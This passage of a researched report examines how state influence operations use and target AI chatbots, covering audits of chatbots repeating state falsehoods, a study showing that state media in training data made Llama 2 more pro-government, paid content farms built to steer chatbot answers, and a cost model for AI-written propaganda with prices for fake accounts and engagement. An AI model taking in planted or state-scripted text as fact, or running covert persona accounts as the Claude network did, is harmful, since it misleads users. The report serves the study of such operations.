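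In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran. They asked each chatbot two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots refuted the stories about three-quarters of the time. For instance, all six rejected the premise that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

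NPR also compared chatbots with search engines, which the 2025 audits had not done. It counted a search as a failure if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search engines and cited state-linked sites about as often. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to refute the stories most of the time. On this evidence, chatbots protect users from planted stories slightly better than search engines do, at least in English.

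The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a different Russian operation, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which Yevgeny Prigozhin created and the EU has sanctioned. Miller (2026) reports in *AI Manipulation* that 16.6% of the 3,000 answers served the operation's purpose, and another 30.9% used its claims without warning that the source was illegitimate. About 52% refuted the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).

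| Test | Chatbots or models | Answers | False claim repeated or supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, early 2025 | 10 | 450 | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 416 | 5% |
| Demos, published 2026 | 5 | 3,000 | 17% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 | 180 | At most about a quarter, including muddled answers |

These percentages don't form a trend, because each team chose its own stories and scoring rules. Each team also started from claims already known to be false, and none estimated how often real users ask about such claims, which only the AI companies could measure.

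### How ordinary state media shift a model's answers

A government can affect chatbots without targeting them. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens with China's domestic media. Margaret Roberts worked on both this paper and the earlier study of the Zhanggong emails.

The researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They searched for long strings of words from these articles in CulturaX, a public training dataset, and found matches in 3.1 million of its Chinese documents. That is 1.64% of them, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matches came from known government or news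 sites, so most of the text spread because other people copied it.

The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by training Llama 2, an older open-weight model, on more of it. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a smaller effect. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model described China as a democracy, where the original had described it as an autocracy.

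Commercial models behave as this would predict. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time on Chinese politics, and about half the time on other subjects. Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English.

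The comparison across countries shows only a correlation, and censorship in China may matter as much as scripted news, since deleted criticism never reaches a training set. Nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model without state media to see how its answers change. But the experiment with Llama 2 shows that training on state media can make a model's answers more pro-government. Messing, another member of the team, repeated the comparison with current models across 38 countries and found that the pattern has lasted, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers.

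Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional. The party wrote those articles for Chinese readers, and wrote some of them before chatbots existed. Unlike the Pravda network, the party could make newspapers print its text, and the public copied it. Chatbots also find state media when they search the web. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Anchorchange's *Voters are using AI to fact check* reports that about 15% of the answers cited a foreign state-controlled outlet, as did 35% of those on foreign policy. Readers can see the source when a chatbot cites Xinhua, but not when it repeats phrasing it has absorbed from Xinhua.

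### Governments that pay for it

Some states have now commissioned content meant to influence chatbots. Israel's contract is public because American law requires firms that work for foreign governments to register. In September 2025 Clock Tower X, a company run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered for $6 million of work on Israel's behalf. Most of it concerned social media content for young Americans, but the filing also lists websites and content intended to influence how GPT models frame their answers. Nobody has publicly measured whether any answers changed. Registration makes the arrangement less secret than a Russian one, though someone reading a chatbot's answer would not see who had paid for the websites behind it.

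The Social Design Agency's imitation of Wikipedia for Germany has the same purpose. International Intrigue's *How to poison a chatbot* describes the site's pages as designed to rank well in searches and so steer AI answers.

Such projects draw on an ordinary commercial trade. Companies already pay specialists to get their products into chatbots' answers, and Miller counts more than 50 firms that offer this. In *Kreml, Hasbara i chatboty*, Boliński (2026) calls content farms a normal service in the public relations industry and describes one Russian operation aimed at chatbots, with 286 sites and 17,000 articles a day.

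### An old goal with a new intermediary?

Influence operations were placing material long before chatbots. Iran's invented journalists placed it with editors while the Pravda network was, perhaps, placing it in search results. Live search differs mostly in practical ways: no editor has to be convinced, nobody but the user sees the answer and can object to it, and the chatbot can draw that answer from a page no person has ever opened. Publishing in volume is therefore useful in a way it rarely was on social media.

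The audience is still small. In a test by Alyukov and colleagues, about 1% of answers used the network's pages to support a false claim, even though the questions were chosen to elicit such claims. At that rate, about 100,000 people a month would have to ask similar questions for chatbots to mislead as many people as the 955 who visit the English site. Even a chatbot that deliberately argues a political line may change little. In an experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert steering moved opinion by about one point.

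An influence operation could pursue a new goal by affecting a model's training. A planted story gives its readers one claim, but the extra articles in Llama 2's training data changed its answer to a general question about what kind of country China is. So far, only governments that control much of the writing in a language are known to have that kind of influence, and they got it by accident. A flood of cheaply produced articles would have its best chance of doing the same in languages with little text online, such as Irish, in which the Pravda network already publishes.

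## Labour, reach and effect compared across the cases

The Pravda network publishes more than most operations but has fewer readers than most of them. The table compares its record with those of the other operations.

| Operation | Goal | What a model did | Change in output | Reach | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhanggong commentators, 2013–14 | Distraction, and credit from superiors | Nothing | None | Unknown | Unmeasured |
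| Internet Research Agency, 2014–17 | Division among Americans, help for Trump | Nothing | None | About 32 million US Twitter users, but 1% of users received 70% of exposures | No detectable change in attitudes or votes |
| Social Design Agency | Less Western support for Ukraine | Comments, translation, images, video | Unknown, since staff inflated their counts | Mostly small, with a few widely seen hoaxes | None shown |
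| DC Weekly and CopyCop | Discredit Ukraine's government | Rewrote news with a slant | 2.4 times as many articles a day | Almost none for filler, wide for some invented stories | Members of Congress repeated one story |
| Chinese police-linked teams | Silence critics, attack foreign politicians | Reports, and reportedly writing and profiling | Unknown | Under 150 of 50,000 posts passed 300 shares or comments | Operators claim that some critics went quiet |
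| Six other Chinese campaigns | Attack critics and US policy | Comments, cartoons, work reports | Unknown | Category One to low Category Three | None shown |
| Persona network run with Claude | Push clients' politics | Chose and wrote replies | Unknown | Tens of thousands of real users, nothing viral | Unmeasured |
| Rybar | Promote Russia, sell services | Comments, translation, proposals | Unknown | 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one prompt | Unmeasured |
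| Dark Clark | Damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America | Mostly work reports | Little, since staff wrote most articles | Category Five | A politician proposed an entry ban |
| Bogus Bylines | Iran's case against the United States | Polished articles and pitches | No more articles a month than a human team placed in 2020 | Category Four | Unmeasured |
| Pravda network | Possibly, to reach chatbots | Machine translation | Unknown | 955 visitors a month to one English site | Links in 8–12% of test answers |

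GoLaxy is missing because its documents describe a system that nobody has shown in use.

DC Weekly is the only operation whose output researchers measured before and after it began using a language model, so most of the "change in output" column is blank. The effect column is also nearly empty, because researchers surveyed the real audience of only one operation in the table, the Internet Research Agency, which did not use a language model.

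### What it costs to write 50,000 posts

The police-linked user's figure of 50,000 posts allows a rough estimate of the cost of the writing that a model replaces. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) used press reports on the Internet Research Agency and on Cyber Front Z, a Russian group that seems to be linked to it, to estimate what propagandists pay for text. The example below uses Musser's figures where they exist and guesses for the rest.

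- **Time per post:** 2.4 to 12 minutes, from Musser's range of 5 to 25 posts an hour. The middle value is 4.8 minutes.
- **Wages:** $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, with a middle value of $5.47. These are Russian wages, because no figures for the Chinese teams are public.
- **Length:** 40 tokens a post. Tokens are the word fragments by which companies charge, and 40 of them make about 30 English words.
- **Price of model output:** $0.00006 a token, which OpenAI charged for GPT-4 in 2023. An operator in late 2026 can get text at least as good for less, so this is an upper limit.
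- **Checking:** staff check a draft four times as fast as they could write a post, and can use four drafts in five. Both numbers are guesses, though one study of programmers that Musser cites implies a speed-up of 4.26.

In Musser's model, the cost of each usable post is

(w / αL + c) / p

where w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, α is how many times faster checking is than writing, c is the price of generating one draft, and p is the share of drafts that staff can use.

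| | Fast writers, low wages | Middle | Slow writers, high wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff write every post | $2,800 | $22,000 | $95,300 |
| Staff check a model's drafts | $1,000 | $7,000 | $29,900 |
| A model writes and nobody checks | $120 | $120 | $120 |

In the middle case, using a model saves about $15,000 if staff check its drafts and nearly $22,000 if they don't. Writing everything by hand would take about 4,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work for two of the 300 operators in the user's province.

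Whether a model is worth using depends on how much of its text is usable, and hardly at all on the price of its output. Musser allows that an operator who runs a model on its own machines, as the police teams reportedly did, might pay ten times as much, which would bring the bill for unchecked posts to $1,200. If staff check drafts α times as fast as they write posts, and can use a share p of the drafts, a model saves labour roughly when α is greater than 1/p. Staff who check four times as fast as they write would therefore need to be able to use more than a quarter of the drafts.

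Fewer than 150 of the posts got more than 300 shares or comments. In the middle case, each of those posts therefore cost at least $147 if staff wrote everything, $47 if they checked drafts, and 80 cents if nobody checked the drafts.

Those 150 posts are a poor measure of how many posts real people noticed. A post that thousands of people read but nobody shared would fall below the line, and an operator can buy enough comments to put a post above it. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* cites a 2022 finding that about €10 buys 200 fake comments. At that price, 300 comments cost €15, so lifting all 150 posts over the line would cost about €2,250, even if nobody read them. Fifty thousand comments would cost about €2,500, far below the middle estimate for writing posts by hand. Cheap comments were on sale before ChatGPT came out, though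 they may be too crude for an operation that wants to argue a case.

### More posts, more accounts or placed articles

If the operators use the saving to double their output, checked drafts for 100,000 posts cost about $14,000, which is still less than writing 50,000 by hand. If the extra posts do as well as the others, about 300 reach the threshold, and each still costs $47. If the extra posts find no new readers, only 150 reach it, at $94 each. The $94 figure fits CopyCop's record better, since its readership did not grow with its output. That is still below the $147 for posts written by hand, so using the model makes sense for the operator even if every extra post is wasted.

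Accounts can cost more than text. An operator usually needs a phone number that can receive a code to open each account, and dealers sell the use of such numbers in bulk. The Cambridge team found that the average price in the year to July 2025 was $0.26 for a US number and $4.93 for a Japanese one. If platforms remove each account after ten posts, 50,000 posts need 5,000 accounts. US numbers for these accounts would cost $1,300, and Japanese ones nearly $25,000, which is more than the middle estimate for writing every post by hand.

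Operators can often avoid higher prices by registering a Facebook account in a country where accounts are cheap and using it in one where they are expensive. This is harder on Telegram and WhatsApp, where other users can see the phone number. In the month before 61 national elections, account prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers attribute the rise to demand from influence operations.

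A larger cost may be the time staff spend running accounts. Suppose an operation keeps 1,000 accounts, and each needs five minutes of attention a day, 250 days a year, to read the feed, like a few posts and answer replies. That takes about 20,800 hours, which costs $114,000 at the middle wage. Writing the posts by hand brings the total to $136,000. Using a model only to draft posts would cut that total by 11%.

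If an operator pays a fluent writer $20 an hour, and writing and pitching an article takes an eight-hour day, each published article costs $160, assuming editors accept every one. If a model cuts the work to two hours, the cost falls to $40. These figures are close to the $147 and $47 for a widely shared post, so the choice between placing articles and posting depends more on who sees the result than on the cost of writing.

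A language model saves an operator more money when editors reject articles. If editors accept one article in five and the operator writes a new one each time, a published article costs $800 by hand and $200 with a model. The lower cost makes it easier to keep pitching after rejections.

### Translation, code, research and reports

Operators now use models not only to write posts but also to translate articles, write code to log in to several accounts, collect data on users, build profiles of targets and, above all, write up the results for superiors. AI companies probably undercount these uses. In October 2025, OpenAI called requests to translate a text, change some code or build a website a "gray zone" because the same request could come from an ordinary customer.

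Interviews with people outside the AI companies give a different view of the labour. For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India for a total of 64 hours around the two countries' 2024 elections. This is a separate work from the DC Weekly study, which has almost the same name. In Taiwan they interviewed fact-checkers, researchers, officials and others who try to counter manipulation. In India they also interviewed influencers, consultants and advertisers who make political content.

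Most of those trying to counter manipulation had expected a wave of deceptive deepfakes, and saw few. The researchers found that AI helped in three other ways:

- **It varied the text.** One Indian influencer said that posts need different wording because people who watch for spam notice repetition. Operators in India still paid people to do the posting, because their labour was cheap.
- **It turned text into video.** Fact-checkers found video harder to trace, since most video platforms have no tool for searching by image.
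- **It crossed languages.** A political consultant from northern India could now work anywhere in the country, because local staff used ChatGPT to send him reports in broken but usable English. In Taiwan, mistakes in converting mainland China's simplified characters to the traditional ones had long exposed foreign accounts, and AI helps operators avoid them.

Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, compared the flood of messages before the election to a cyberattack that overloads a website, calling it "a denial of service on the democratic language". King and colleagues attributed the same flooding strategy to China's commentators.

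Indian campaigns used a grey market for distribution. They hired influencers, paid content farms for posts and sent messages directly to people on encrypted apps. One client hired a commenting service, then discovered that its accounts had earlier posted for the party she opposed. The interviews therefore support the cost example, in which a model makes text cheap but operators still pay for an audience.

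The study has limits. The researchers interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so their account of foreign troll groups there comes from outside observers. The Indian creators were mostly domestic campaigners with reputations to protect, and they feared lawsuits and losing clients. A foreign intelligence service has much less to fear from either. The fieldwork ended in June 2024, before AI agents that can carry out long tasks were common.

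### Could agents make distribution cheaper?

An AI agent can open an app, read a feed and decide what to do next, so it could take over the account care that costs $114,000 in the example. If each account used 20,000 tokens a day, a thousand accounts would use five billion tokens in 250 days. That would cost $300,000 at GPT-4's 2023 price, more than the staff. But Musser notes that GPT-3.5 was already 30 times cheaper, and at its price the tokens would cost $10,000. An operation that could run its accounts on a cheap model would save about $100,000, roughly seven times what it saves by having staff check drafts.

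Agents could plausibly cut the labour of distribution more than chatbots cut the labour of writing. The Claude persona network had already handed much of its distribution work to Claude in 2025, and the Cambridge researchers mention a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI for automated conversations. Agents could also search for editors and pitch to hundreds of them.

Language models could not remove the other costs of distribution. Dealers still need SIM cards, influencers still charge fees, and an account with 57 views a tweet does not gain an audience just because software runs it. But fake popularity is cheap. NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, tested the market in autumn 2025 for *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (2026). PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that about €252 bought over 100,000 fake engagements from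 more than 30,000 accounts, and that on most platforms the majority were still in place four weeks later. Bought engagement might lead a platform's ranking system to show a post to real people, but the experiment's totals do not measure how often that happens.

Scammers have gone further than propagandists in automating contact with strangers. In February 2026 OpenAI described a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men. Paid advertisements targeting men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining led to an AI chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, and staff using ChatGPT then took over on Telegram. The scammers' messages suggested that they were handling hundreds of targets at a time, though OpenAI could not verify this. The chatbot saved labour in making first contact, but OpenAI thought the advertisements were a key reason people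 responded.

Scammers can pay for advertisements with the money victims send, but propagandists earn nothing from persuading a reader, so a sponsor has to pay for every conversation. Most contractors' sponsors seem content with post counts and press clippings. This may explain why scammers automated conversations with their targets before propagandists did.

### Biases in the evidence

Each AI company can monitor only its own users, and none can monitor open-weight models running on other people's machines. A ban may therefore move an operator to a model the company can't monitor instead of stopping it. OpenAI reported that an influence operation Anthropic exposed in 2025, apparently the Claude persona network, was linked to an operator OpenAI had banned the year before. Adding the two companies' cases together would count that operator twice.

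Careless operators, such as the police-linked user and CopyCop's staff, are easier to catch. More careful teams may use models better and reach more people, in which case the known cases understate how effective these operations can be. But while a careful operator can hide its use of a model, a campaign that millions of people see is hard to hide from platforms and journalists. The absence of known successes on that scale is therefore stronger evidence that none occurred than the absence of known careful operators is that none exist.

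Operators, by contrast, exaggerate in their own reports, as Dark Clark and the Social Design Agency did. The police-linked user's figure of 50,000 posts may also be inflated, in which case the cost example overstates the saving.

Public reach also understates harassment, and it may understate the Indian campaigns too, because investigators cannot count what people forward in an encrypted group.

The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have reasons to say that their products gave propagandists little help. When OpenAI says this, it is more believable on points outsiders can check, such as public view counts, than on what its models contributed out of public view.

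### New tools for the same old job?

Ben Nimmo of OpenAI has held much the same position since 2024. *‘Evolution, not revolution’* reported that in October 2025 he described his team's findings as "new tools to do the same old job", such as a Chinese operation that generated its posts instead of writing them by hand. He added that in AI "evolution moves fast". His colleague Michael Flossman said that every case they had disrupted showed small gains in efficiency and no new capabilities. OpenAI's report on Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines reached a similar conclusion a year later.

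Others see a change in kind. NATO StratCom COE's *Beyond Spam Bots* (2026) describes a "fundamental transformation" in online disinformation. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the Cambridge study, says bots can now adapt their messages to the accounts they address, which makes them more persuasive and harder to spot. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms of agents to remove the limits that held back human operators.

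The two accounts differ partly because Nimmo describes operations that OpenAI has already caught, while Schroeder and colleagues mostly describe what agents could do in future. The evidence so far favours Nimmo, because the operations that reached furthest relied on forged letters, real employees, editors and influencers. But OpenAI's cases come disproportionately from people who use a chatbot as an office assistant, and they will naturally appear to be doing the same work as before.

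The Claude persona network and the attempt to recruit informants in Syria fit his description badly. Both were small and had no known political effect, but in each the model did more than speed up work the same people were already doing.

OpenAI's October 2025 report suggests a useful test of whether operators build new workflows around AI. If a handful of people supervised thousands of accounts, and AI agents attracted real followers to them, that would be strong evidence for a change in kind. More operations generating comments for accounts with no followers would support Nimmo's view, however many comments they produced.
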